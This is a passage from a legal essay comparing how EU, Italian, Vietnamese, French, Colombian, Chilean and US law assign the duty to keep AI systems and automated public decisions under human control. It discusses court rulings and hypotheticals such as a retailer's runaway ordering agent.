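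Even after those dates, many systems will have nobody with duties under Article 14. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers and ends only when the design changes significantly. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could reach new hospitals years later with nobody obliged to make it stoppable. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so it will matter a good deal whether a particular public hospital counts as a public authority.

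Cross-references can also fail when legislators move part of a statute. The Omnibus took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to recital 42, these are to reflect four individual articles and Section 2, which includes Article 14. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will have to design it for oversight, but the recital's list omits Article 26, which requires the factory to assign someone competent to oversee it. Employers' other duties under workplace safety law may cover part of the difference.

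The European Commission has so far given more guidance on which systems are high-risk than on who must do what. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared in May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission had missed a 2 February deadline. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the end of the comment period.

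In its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised separate guidelines during 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers, on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described the guidelines on the value chain and on modification as still in development in June. The amended Article 96 also obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Until it does, a hospital that retrains a tool has to judge for itself whether it has become a provider.

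### A duty that nearly moved to the state

The AI literacy rule in Article 4 is different, because it has applied since February 2025 and covers systems of every risk level. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. This matters for human control because someone who does not understand a system's output is badly placed to correct it.

The European Commission tried to move that duty in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025. According to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would have freed companies from the obligation and required the Commission and the member states to foster AI literacy instead. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 Parliament's committees adopted a negotiating position that kept the obligation on providers and deployers, and the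 final law follows it.

So the duty stayed with providers and deployers, but it became weaker. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must support companies in doing this, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. According to the recital, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

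Under the proposal, the untrained nurse could not have said that her hospital had breached Article 4, only that her government had not encouraged the hospital enough. A government can publish course materials, but only the hospital can release her from a shift to attend the course. The final text more sensibly divides the work along those lines.

It also shows that naming a duty-bearer settles only one of the questions left open by a principle addressed to no one. Parliament successfully defended the rule on who is bound, but what they must do became much less demanding. The loss is smaller for high-risk systems because Article 26(2) will require the hospital to choose overseers with the *necessary* competence and training. The hospital could not defend choosing an incompetent overseer by pointing out that Article 4 guarantees no particular level.

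### Italy's principle and the clause that limits it

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 contains a principle much closer to the Vietnamese one. Article 3(3) of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) requires AI systems and general-purpose models to respect human autonomy and decision-making power in their development and application, "assicurando la sorveglianza e l'intervento umano" (ensuring human oversight and intervention). The grammatical subject is the systems and models, and the sentence doesn't name who must ensure the oversight and intervention. The principle is not limited to high-risk systems.

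Under Article 3(5), the Italian law creates no obligations beyond those in the EU AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, and Article 1(2) requires the whole law to be interpreted and applied in conformity with the Act. Italian lawyers therefore cannot fill the gap as the broad reading does in Viet Nam, by binding everyone who develops or uses AI. If the online retailer were Italian, its customers could not use Article 3(3) to argue that somebody had to be able to pause the agent, because the AI Act does not require this and the Italian law cannot add it.

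The clause probably exists partly to protect the EU's single market, since a country that added its own design requirements would interfere with rules meant to be the same everywhere. That reason is weaker for deployers, because Article 26(3) of the AI Act expressly leaves room for other deployer obligations under national law. Italy could therefore have required more of hospitals and employers than it did in Article 3 of its own law.

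How much effect the principle still has depends on how broadly one reads "no new obligations". Read literally, the clause would conflict with other parts of the statute. Article 7(3) gives patients a right to know when AI is in use, and Article 4(4) requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Neither rule is in the AI Act. It makes more sense to read the clause as barring extra requirements for AI systems and models as such, while allowing rules for doctors, parents and employers in their own fields. The reference to obligations "for" systems and models supports this reading but is not conclusive.

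On that reading, Article 3(3) creates no duty by itself but can help interpret provisions that do name somebody. The best example is Article 7(5), which treats AI in health care as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to confirm 200 AI diagnoses an hour. It could argue that a doctor still makes each decision. But if Article 7(5) is read with Article 3(3), a decision should involve real human decision-making power, which a doctor with 18 seconds per patient hardly has. The principle would then affect what the hospital may do without imposing a separate obligation. It is less clear how Article 7(5) applies to the emergency nurse, because it refers to the medical profession and ranking patients may not be the kind of clinical decision it covers.

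The principle has less force in national security. Article 6 excludes the activities of the intelligence services and the armed forces, and some police work, from the law. These activities must still respect constitutional rights and Article 3(4), on democratic life, but Article 6 does not require them to respect Article 3(3).

The Government can also use Article 3(3) as a guide when it writes further rules. The no-new-obligations clause refers to "this law", so it does not obviously restrict a later decree, which could name who must keep a system under human control wherever EU law leaves room. Parliament gave the Government twelve months from the law's entry into force, until 10 October 2026, to adopt the main legislative decrees, including those that adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The Minister of Health had 120 days, until February 2026, to regulate by decree the use of personal data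 in health research. Other health decrees are to specify who may access AI tools in the national health system, which would at least identify the people who could exercise control.

### When a court decides that the actor does not matter

American courts have mostly treated the missing subject as a question about the passive voice. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), Dean's pistol went off by accident while he was robbing a bank, and nobody was hurt. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of ten years for a person who uses or carries a gun during a violent crime "if the firearm is discharged". Dean argued that this covered only deliberate shots, but the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that an accidental one was enough. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a passive verb describes an event without regard to who caused it, and therefore without regard to what that person intended.

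*Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023) applied the same reasoning to a person who had done nothing fraudulent. Kate Bartenwerfer and her future husband David renovated a house in San Francisco as business partners and sold it. David ran the project and concealed defects from the buyer, who won more than $200,000 in damages against both. The couple filed for bankruptcy, which normally cancels debts, except those for money "obtained by" fraud. Kate said she had not known about the concealment, but the Court held unanimously that she still owed the money. Justice Barrett's opinion emphasised that the statute requires a fraud but does not specify who must have committed it.

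One could read Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law the same way, as requiring human control no matter who provides it. On that reading, the law was broken on the night the retailer's agent cancelled 3,000 orders, because nobody could stop the agent.

The US statutes, however, name the person who bears the consequence. The gun law applies to the person who uses or carries the gun, and the bankruptcy rule applies to the debtor. In both, the passive verb only states a condition, and a court can check whether it was met without knowing who brought it about. Article 4(2) names no such person elsewhere in the sentence. If the actor is irrelevant there, a judge can find that human control was missing but has nobody to hold responsible.

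A duty also has to guide people before anything goes wrong. The judge in Dean read the statute after the gun had fired, but somebody has to hire the night manager before the agent misreads a stock file. If a rule requires human control no matter who supplies it, the retailer and the software firm have equally good grounds for leaving the job to each other.

Kate Bartenwerfer owed the debt because partnership law makes partners liable for each other's fraud, and a state court had already held her liable. The bankruptcy statute did not need to specify who committed the fraud because partnership law had already identified who had to pay. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately to stress that the decision concerned partners and did not address fraud by someone with no such connection to the debtor.

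The reasoning does carry over to some provisions on AI. An authority deciding whether to keep a surgical robot off the market needs to know whether people can stop it, and the answer doesn't depend on who made the mistake. Article 14(1) of the EU Act can therefore work as a test of the product. But the authority still needs Article 16 to determine who should receive its order.

In *Bartenwerfer*, the Court acknowledged that context can narrow a passive sentence to a likely set of actors, citing *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977). *Train* is closer to the problem of human control because it concerned work that somebody still had to do. The federal water pollution statute required industry to meet certain discharge limits but did not clearly state who was to set them. Chemical companies argued that the officials who issued permits should set them plant by plant. The Court looked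 to the surrounding provisions to identify the actor, rather than treating the actor as irrelevant, and concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for whole classes of plants by regulation.

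## Why the duty stays with the official in public decisions

When a public body uses AI to make a decision, the law has usually already named who is responsible. A statute gives a particular office the power to transfer a teacher, refuse a visa or exclude a company from a tender, and the office may delegate that power only if the law allows it. If a ministry's software produces a transfer, either the ministry made the decision using the software as a tool and must defend it as its own, or nobody with authority made the decision and it is unlawful. Ragone's *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* ties this rule to constitutional democracy, in which a decision must be attributable to a responsible person who can give reasons for it and answer for it.

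This route answers all four questions that Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law leaves open or vague. The duty binds the office that holds the power. That office must be able to check and justify the system's output, and the person affected by the decision can enforce this duty in court. If the office fails to meet it, the court usually annuls the decision, which deprives it of legal effect. Article 27(2) of the Vietnamese law sets much the same rule for officials, but courts in Italy, France and Colombia reached it without an AI statute.

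The law on public power also covers systems that risk-based AI laws mostly do not regulate. Cerioni (2026), in slides for Italian local authorities, reports a survey of 120 AI projects in public bodies. The bodies themselves classified 95% of the projects as not high-risk. If those classifications are right, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will not apply to those projects, but the law on public power still applies to every decision the projects contribute to.

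### The Italian teachers

In 2015 Italy hired teachers through a national plan under that year's Law 107, and software matched them to posts. Some upper secondary teachers received posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, the posts they had wanted near home went to lower-ranked teachers. The higher-ranked teachers complained that nobody knew how the software worked and that no official had looked at their individual situations. A regional court dismissed their claim in 2016.

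Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, reversed that judgment in *Sentenza 8 aprile 2019, n. 2270* (2019). The court encouraged officials to leave the whole operation to a computer when they have to process large numbers of applications under fixed rules, using verifiable facts and no discretion. It even treated this as a requirement of Article 97 of the Constitution, on good administration. But officials must exercise any discretion beforehand, when they write the rule that the software applies, and cannot leave it to the software. They must also keep testing and updating that rule. The court therefore classed the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form, which must be transparent and reasonable and which judges can review in full.

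The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts, and the court held that this alone invalidated the procedure. The results also seemed to conflict with Law 107, which required the ministry to follow each teacher's order of preference. The court ordered the ministry to pay €6,000 in costs and confirmed the more suitable posts that the ministry had found for the teachers after an interim order in 2017.

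Ruling 2270 put human control mainly at the design stage, before the software runs. Eight months later, the same division of the Consiglio di Stato required control after it runs as well, in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). In a 2016 transfer round, software had sent teachers to provinces far from home although the provinces they had chosen had vacancies. The ministry argued that the algorithm merely translated its instructions into mathematics.

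The court set two minimum guarantees for any public decision that uses an algorithm. People must be able to know the model and its criteria, and the decision must be attributable to the office that holds the power, which must be able to check that the results are logical and lawful. The court relied on Article 22 of the GDPR to conclude that the process must include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision. The first paragraph of Article 22 does not say who must provide it. The answer came from the statute that conferred the power, which already determined whose decision it was. The court added that the official in charge of a procedure plainly cannot be a machine unless a law expressly says so. With these safeguards, it saw no reason to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions.

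The requirement of a human check did not decide the case, however. The lower court had ruled against the ministry partly because an algorithm had replaced administrative activity altogether, when computers may only assist it. Other judgments took a similar line. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote the judges' question of whether the size of a procedure can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. The editor of a published copy of TAR Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), on another group of transferred teachers, notes that ruling 2270 seems partly to conflict with it. In ruling 8472 the Consiglio di Stato kept the lower court's result but replaced its reasoning, again relying on nobody being able to understand the allocation. The ruling is therefore strong authority that an agency loses if it cannot explain its algorithm, but weaker authority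 that it loses because no human could have overridden the algorithm.

Legislators later strengthened the human check, at least for public procurement. Article 30 of the 2023 procurement code, which Cerioni reproduces, repeats the court's formula on the human contribution almost word for word. According to her slides, a decision made without this "riserva di umanità" (reservation for humans) can be annulled.

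### French limits on software that rewrites its own rules

In France, a 2018 bill on personal data allowed public bodies to make individual decisions based on an algorithm alone. Senators challenged it in the constitutional court before it came into force. They argued that officials would stop assessing individual cases. They also argued that some software can learn and revise its own rules, so the administration would no longer know which rules it had applied and would have handed its rule-making power to a machine. They relied on Article 21 of the Constitution, which gives that power to the Prime Minister, and on the guarantee of rights in Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration.

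In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld this provision in full. It concluded that nobody had given up any power, because the software only applies rules and criteria that the controller has set in advance, and the bill did not let officials depart from existing law. The court also relied on several safeguards. The agency must state in its decision that the decision rests on an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If the person appeals to the agency, it must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions.

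The court also held that the controller must master the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. A learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

A legislature can authorise decisions in which no human takes part, so the rule against handing public power to a machine is not absolute. The agency must still set the rules, validate any changes and provide a human when someone appeals. This is less than the Italian formula requires, because a French citizen who never appeals may never have a human look at the case.

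The duty to explain probably excludes more systems today than the rule on self-revision does. A language model with fixed parameters does not revise its own rules, but few agencies could explain in detail why it recommended refusing a particular benefit.

### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Judges also hold public power, and a labour judge in Colombia used ChatGPT to supplement his reasoning in an appeal. The case was a *tutela*, an action to protect fundamental rights, which a mother had brought for her son, who is diagnosed with autism. She objected to the fees his health insurer charged for his care.

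The constitutional court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). According to the Italian commentary *La sentenza T-323/2024*, the court relied on the right to due process and found that the judge had not violated it. Under the test summarised in a Corte Constitucional bulletin (2024), courts may use AI in a considered and reasoned way, as long as it does not replace human rationality, and the judge must meet duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy.

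Like the Vietnamese law, the requirement that "AI must not replace human reasoning" does not say who must follow it. The court could easily apply it to the judge because deciding the case was already the judge's job. Neither the company that built the chatbot nor the court's administrators had the power to decide the case, so neither could have owed the duty.

The Corte Constitucional ordered the insurer to stop charging the boy fees and to authorise transport for him and a companion. It also urged judicial staff to follow its guidance and ordered the judiciary's governing body, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to send the ruling to every court in the country. The Consejo wrote its *ABC de la Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) to comply, according to the guide itself. None of these orders set a judgment aside because of AI. The test implies that a judge who let a chatbot decide would violate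 due process, but the court did not have to say what would then happen to the judgment.

### Italian rulings in 2025 and 2026

The newer Italian rulings mostly apply the 2019 principles, but one draws a distinction that could narrow them. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes the Council of State's ruling 4857 of 2025, which separates algorithmic decisions from software that merely supports a decision left strictly to humans. The court regarded such software as an ordinary use of computers in administration. The distinction is sensible for a spreadsheet, but it also gives an agency a reason to call its system "support" even if officials never depart from the result.

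In ruling 1895 of 2026, the Lazio regional court held that automated procedures must keep the reservation for humans. The legal basis, which Cerioni quotes in full, consists of Articles 3, 24 and 97 of the Constitution (on equality, the right of defence and good administration), the 1990 law on administrative procedure, which requires verifiable reasons, and the digital administration code. The quoted passage does not mention Law 132/2025, which may have come too late for the disputed decision. The court evidently reached its conclusion without needing that law.

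Law 132/2025 sets a much more specific rule for public bodies than its general principle of human autonomy. Under Article 14, AI may only support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. People must also be able to know how the system works and trace its use, as Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) note. The limit to support is hard to reconcile with ruling 2270, which encouraged officials to leave rule-bound tasks entirely to a computer. A court could reconcile them by treating the official who approves the rules as the person who decides, though that stretches the meaning of "support". Public bodies must also comply using their existing staff and money.

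### An official who signs whatever the system proposes

Suppose a housing officer receives 300 proposed refusals a day and signs them all. On paper, this satisfies the rule on public power, because the competent office took every decision. An agency could also argue that ruling 8472 requires only a human *capable* of rejecting the result, and that the officer could have rejected any of them.

That argument is weak. The Consiglio di Stato also held that a check on the logic and correctness of the results must be guaranteed, so the check has to actually take place. Two recent visa cases support this reading, although neither involved AI. They concern the Schengen Information System, a database in which European states flag people for each other's authorities. Loscerbo (2026), in *SIS Alerts and Entry Visa Refusals*, reports that in May 2026 the Lazio court annulled the refusal of a study visa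 by the Italian consulate in Istanbul to a student whom Greece had flagged. Many administrations had treated such alerts as almost automatic grounds for refusal. According to the Associazione Legali Immigrazionisti's *Schengen SIS Alert Cannot Automatically Cancel a Visa* (2026), the same court had reached a similar result in a case where a visa was cancelled after a consulate had issued it. If an alert from another government cannot replace the consul's own assessment, a score from a computer program presumably cannot either.

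The applicant's main difficulty is proof, because an officer's signature looks the same whether or not the officer studied the file. In ruling 758 of 2026, the regional court for the Marche heard a challenge from a company excluded from a tender. The company argued that the report behind the decision was so illogical and generic that somebody must have produced it with AI, without declaring this or checking the result. Cerioni reports that the authority won, because the activity was only research and the company had not proved any use of AI. Article 30 of the procurement code gives bidders a right to know about automated decisions that concern them, but a bidder who receives no notice still has to show that the decision was automated.

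Proof would be easier if agencies had to record how long officials spend on each case and how often they depart from the proposal. A court would also need some idea of what counts as a real contribution. Cerioni describes an experiment at the regional council of Calabria, where a chatbot helped to handle a difficult request for access to documents. The human operator noticed that the material was incomplete and added published accounts, and the chatbot then refined its answer. A judge can examine a contribution of that sort because it leaves a record. Experiments on human overseers are a more direct way than case law to find out whether officials can keep this up over 300 cases a day.

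### An agency that cannot examine the system it bought

Suppose the officer wants to check the refusals, but the software company will not disclose how its product works. The agency can hardly verify that a result is lawful if it doesn't know what produced it, so it might argue that the duty should move to the company.

The Consiglio di Stato rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that companies that supply such tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The Conseil constitutionnel reached a similar result by ruling that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. In both countries, secrecy leaves the duty with the agency and restricts how the agency may use the product. This also meets O'Neill's condition that a duty-bearer must be able to perform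 the duty, because an agency that cannot examine a system can still decide the cases without it, though more slowly and at greater cost.

A ruling that secrecy is no excuse does not give the agency access to the source code. Benelli notes that, depending on the contract, a vendor may keep exclusive rights in the code and refuse access to third parties, so the agency has to secure access when it buys the system. Article 30 of the procurement code requires this for the systems that public bodies use to run their own tenders. They must ensure that the source code, its documentation and anything else needed to understand the system's logic are available, and they must include maintenance clauses for correcting errors. The words "anything else" matter for AI because the source code of a trained model reveals little about why it ranked one applicant above another. The article does not cover software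 that a consulate buys to assess visa applications, and *Intelligenza artificiale e PA* (Marchetti and Rangone, 2026) still lists access to algorithms among the unresolved issues for public bodies.

Paying a private company to do the checking is no solution. In *Delibera n. 116* (2026), Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, considered a public body that had paid private firms since 2022 to collect the documents proving that bidders met the legal requirements. The case did not involve AI, but ANAC found that the main problem was that the body had outsourced verification.

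### What annulment achieves, and what it leaves to the vendor

Annulment suits people who cannot find out what went wrong inside a system. The Italian teachers succeeded because the ministry could not explain the result. They did not have to identify a programming error or prove that anyone was careless. The ministry also found them posts closer to what they had asked for, which was more useful than a declaration.

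The remedy is slow, however. The teachers in ruling 2270 received their offers in September 2015, and the ministry corrected their posts in August 2018. The remedy also mainly helps those who sue. A colleague with an equally inexplicable posting who did not go to court gained a precedent to cite but was not transferred. After an annulment, the agency may lawfully reach the same result again if it can now justify it.

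Annulment does not directly affect the vendor. The orders in the teachers' cases were addressed to the ministry, and no software company was a party. A vendor in that position does not have to repair its product, disclose its code, compensate the applicant or warn other agencies that use the same system. The ministry can try to recover its losses under the contract if it negotiated suitable terms. Otherwise the vendor, which knows most about the fault, has only a commercial reason to fix it.

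The route also applies only to the use of public power. When the online retailer's agent cancelled 3,000 orders, the retailer was not exercising a power that a statute had given to a public office, so a customer cannot ask an administrative court to annul the cancellation. The customer has to find a rule that binds private companies.

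## How general clauses have been enforced against private companies

Constitutions and treaties mostly address governments, so a customer with a complaint against a company normally looks for an ordinary statute. But courts have sometimes applied constitutional and treaty provisions to companies, even where the text gives companies no express duty. The most relevant case for human control is *Girardi v. Emotiv*, which Chile's Supreme Court decided on 9 August 2023. The clause at issue requires technology to serve people but doesn't specify who must ensure that it does.

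### A headset and a clause about serving people

In October 2021 Chile added a paragraph to Article 19(1) of its Constitution. The first sentence requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. The second requires the law to regulate the use of technology on people and especially to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. As in Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law, the grammatical subject of the first sentence is not a person. The Chilean text does identify the beneficiaries, because Article 19 opens with what the Constitution guarantees to everyone.

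Guido Girardi, a doctor and former president of the Senate, was one of the five senators who proposed the amendment. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a wireless headset he had bought online from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), the headset's sensors record the brain's electrical activity and yield data on the wearer's gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. Girardi accepted Emotiv's terms when he opened a cloud account and again when he linked the headset to it. He used the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings, and Emotiv kept them on its servers.

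He then brought a protection action, a fast constitutional remedy under Article 20 for people who suffer arbitrary or illegal interference with certain rights, including those in Article 19(1). Article 20 does not specify who must have interfered, so Chileans can use it against companies as well as the state. Article 6 also makes the Constitution binding on every person, institution and group but, like the broad reading of the Vietnamese law, does not settle who must do what.

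Girardi argued that somebody could hack his brain data, trace them back to him, sell them or use them for purposes he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had consented, that he had never asked it to delete anything, and that these risks were hypothetical. It added that its research data were anonymous and therefore outside Chile's data protection law.

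### From dismissal to a finding of violation

The Court of Appeals of Santiago dismissed the action in May 2023. Pino Pino (2025) explains in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* that the court treated the case as a dispute about a sale and personal data. A threat to a constitutional right must be current, concrete and serious, but the risks Girardi described could arise on any platform that handles personal data. He had consented at every stage, and nothing showed that Emotiv had been careless or had refused to delete his data. The court still ordered Emotiv to delete the data within 15 days, because the company was willing to do so.

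The Supreme Court of Chile reversed that judgment. It called the new paragraph a "mandato directo de protección" (direct mandate of protection) but did not say who had received the mandate.

The Court then rejected Emotiv's argument about anonymous data. Law 20.120, a separate statute on scientific research on human beings, requires prior, express and informed consent that covers the purpose of the research. A customer who accepts a product's terms has not given that consent, even tacitly. The Court held that a company still needs this consent even if it later makes the data anonymous. ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*, a law firm's favourable account of the ruling, concludes that device makers and researchers must obtain clear, prior and express consent for the exact use of such data.

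The Court held that the state must pay special attention to technologies of this kind, and that the competent authority must examine them before anyone may sell or use them in Chile. It found that Emotiv had violated the rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy by selling Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority.

This last step is hard to follow given the facts in the judgment. The Institute of Public Health, Chile's regulator of medical products, had told the lower court that Insight needed neither an authorisation nor an entry in the health register, and the Ministry of Health had agreed. The only missing document the court identified was a customs certificate. The court thus found that Emotiv had violated the Constitution partly because it had not undergone an evaluation, even though the Institute, which would have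 carried it out, had said that no rule required one.

The orders were much narrower than what Girardi had asked for.

| Girardi's request | Court of Appeals | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Delete his brain data | Granted, within 15 days | Granted, without further formalities |
| Change the privacy policy for users in Chile | Refused | No order to Emotiv; agencies to review how it handles data |
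| Stop sales in Chile until the policy changes | Refused | No order to Emotiv; agencies to review sale and use |

Emotiv lost in the Supreme Court, but its duty was essentially the same as after its earlier win. The new orders were for the Institute and the customs authority, which had to assess the headset using their existing powers and make whatever decision the law required.

### A regulator without jurisdiction

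The Institute carried out the assessment and found that Insight fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the Institute considered in its technical report of March 2024 whether the headset was intended for medical purposes, and contact with the brain was not enough to make it a medical device. Emotiv presents Insight as a product for research and personal use, so the Institute concluded that it was not one. A resolution of 31 May 2024 then determined the headset's regulatory status. The Institute had given the lower court essentially the same answer before the ruling.

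In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) criticise the Supreme Court for not identifying a legal basis for the Institute's new role. The outcome supports their criticism, because telling a regulator to use its powers does not help if it has almost none over the product. The ruling therefore names a duty-bearer, as O'Neill demands, but does not meet her condition that the duty-bearer be able to act.

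The legislature could fix this, since the constitutional paragraph itself calls for a statute. Senators introduced a bill to do so in 2020. Belisario and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to revive it, but Stanford Law School reports that the Senate has passed it and that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was hearing presentations on it in April 2026. Chile has also enacted a new data protection law, Law 21.719 of 2024, which creates a specialised agency. That agency may be better suited than a medical products regulator to supervise a consumer headset.

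### Whether the constitutional paragraph did any work

Critics say that ordinary privacy and data law would have been enough. Pino Pino argues that the Supreme Court mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting it or using it to decide anything, and that this was really a data protection case. Belisario and colleagues point out that Article 19(4) of the Constitution already protected personal data and that Law 19.628, the data protection statute of 1999, let people have their data deleted. The Court could have relied on these provisions, yet it never decided whether brain activity counts as personal data. The three lawyers also think the lawsuit was staged to promote the pending bill, by a plaintiff who had chosen to run the risk he complained of.

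The best reply is that the Court of Appeals had applied ordinary data law to the same facts and found no breach. Part of the difficulty was that this law covered only data about an identifiable person. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino's *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* argues that such rules fit brain data badly, because a recording that identifies nobody today may do so later as techniques improve, and because the rules consider separate items of data rather than what software can infer from them. (The article also says the health authority confirmed that Insight lacked the necessary authorisations, but the judgment records the opposite.) Stanford Law School adds that the new paragraph gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status, which general privacy rules do not.

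The critics are right about deletion, which Emotiv had offered anyway. Their case is weaker for the research data, although another ordinary statute, Law 20.120, filled the gap there. The paragraph seems to have mattered most to the demand that an authority examine the headset before anyone sells it, which no statute required. That demand led only to the Institute's finding that it had no jurisdiction.

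*Girardi* is good evidence that a court can find a foreign company in breach of constitutional guarantees that do not mention companies, but poor evidence that a court would order a company to keep an AI system under human control. The constitutional paragraph expressly protects brain data, and the Court did not give its sentence about serving people any separate effect. Emotiv could also delete a file once and on its own, whereas human control requires design, staff and supervision for as long as a system runs, often from several companies. Under Chile's Civil Code, a judgment binds only the parties, so this one placed no duty on other headset makers.

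If the customer whose order the retailer's agent cancelled lived in Chile, she could show a concrete loss, which Girardi could not. She might rely on the right to property in Article 19(24), which Article 20 also covers. A court could plausibly order the retailer to honour her purchase. It is much less likely to make the retailer add a pause button and keep a manager on call, because even Girardi's request for a new privacy policy led only to a review by agencies.

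### How an equal-pay rule for states came to bind an airline

Lawyers call the application of a constitutional or treaty provision between private parties its *horizontal effect*. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave the classic example in *Defrenne v. Sabena* on 8 April 1976. The Belgian airline Sabena had paid Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess, less than its male cabin stewards for work that both sides accepted was identical. Article 119 of the European Economic Community's founding treaty required each member state to ensure equal pay for men and women doing equal work. It mentioned employers only in its definition of pay and placed no express duty on them, but Defrenne sued hers for the difference.

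The Court held that she could rely on Article 119. In its view, the reference to member states included their courts, which had to apply the rule in the cases before them. The Belgian state owned most of Sabena, but the reasoning did not depend on that, and the Court expressly extended the rule to contracts between individuals. It did so under certain conditions:

1. The provision must be mandatory. Article 119 set a result that states had to achieve by a deadline, and the deadline had passed. The word "principle" did not make it a vague declaration, because the treaty uses that word for its fundamental rules.
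2. A court must be able to recognise a breach from the criteria in the provision itself. Equal work and equal pay were sufficient criteria when a man and a woman did the same job in the same establishment.
3. The breach must not be one that a court can identify only with the help of more detailed legislation. Some indirect and disguised discrimination was of that kind, so Article 119 did not bind employers to that extent until legislators had acted.

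The Court also barred workers who had not already brought a claim from relying on Article 119 for pay periods before the judgment. It did so because governments had delayed, the European Commission had not taken them to court, and employers had reason to believe that their pay scales were lawful. A court that followed Raz could limit a newly recognised duty of human control to the future in the same way.

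### Whether a principle of human control would pass

Courts outside the EU do not have to follow *Defrenne*, but its conditions are a useful test for Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law. The provision probably meets the first condition, because it is worded as a requirement and, after *Defrenne*, its place in a list of principles is not a serious objection. Italy's similar principle fails the test because Article 3(5) of the Italian law excludes any obligation beyond those in the EU AI Act.

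The second and third conditions separate the existence of human control from its adequacy. A court could enforce the first and leave the second to the legislature, as the European Court did with direct and indirect discrimination. It can recognise a complete absence of control without any regulation, as on the night when the retailer's agent cancelled 3,000 orders and nobody on duty could stop it. But it cannot tell from the word "control" whether a nurse has enough time to check a ranking, or whether one person may supervise ten systems, so those questions need more detailed rules.

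Identifying the defendant is harder. *Defrenne* did not need to make a clear defendant a condition, because employers pay wages and so plainly had to pay more. The same court made the point explicit in *Bauer* (2018), holding that a worker's right to paid annual leave by its nature entails a duty on the employer, including a private one. A duty to keep AI under human control does not by its nature fall on the retailer rather than the software firm. The facts sometimes point to one of them, for example if the product has no pause function. If either company could have prevented the problem, the principle gives the court no standard for choosing between them.

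An EU case from 2014 suggests how such a claim might fail. Article 27 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says workers must be guaranteed information and consultation, in the cases and under the conditions laid down in EU and national law. It does not say that the employer must guarantee this. In *Association de médiation sociale*, a trade union tried to use Article 27 against a private association in Marseille. The Court held that it could not, because the article needs more specific rules to take full effect. Chile's paragraph also leaves the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" to the law. Article 4(2) does not refer to other law in this way, which helps a claimant slightly, but it is no more specific.

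A human-control principle would therefore meet the *Defrenne* conditions only in extreme cases with one obvious defendant, such as a company that builds its own agent, runs it for its own business and gives nobody the means to stop it.

Courts can also use a constitutional provision indirectly, to interpret a duty that private law already places on someone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did this in *Lüth* (1958), after a civil court had ordered a Hamburg official to stop calling for a boycott of a film by a director who had worked for the Nazis. It held that civil courts must interpret the open-ended terms of private law in light of basic rights, and that the order violated the official's freedom of expression. A judge could similarly interpret a retailer's existing duty of care to include some way to stop its AI agent. The constitutional principle would then help define a duty that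 the retailer already owes under private law. This seems more promising than relying on a general clause alone to bind a company.

### The state as the duty-bearer of last resort

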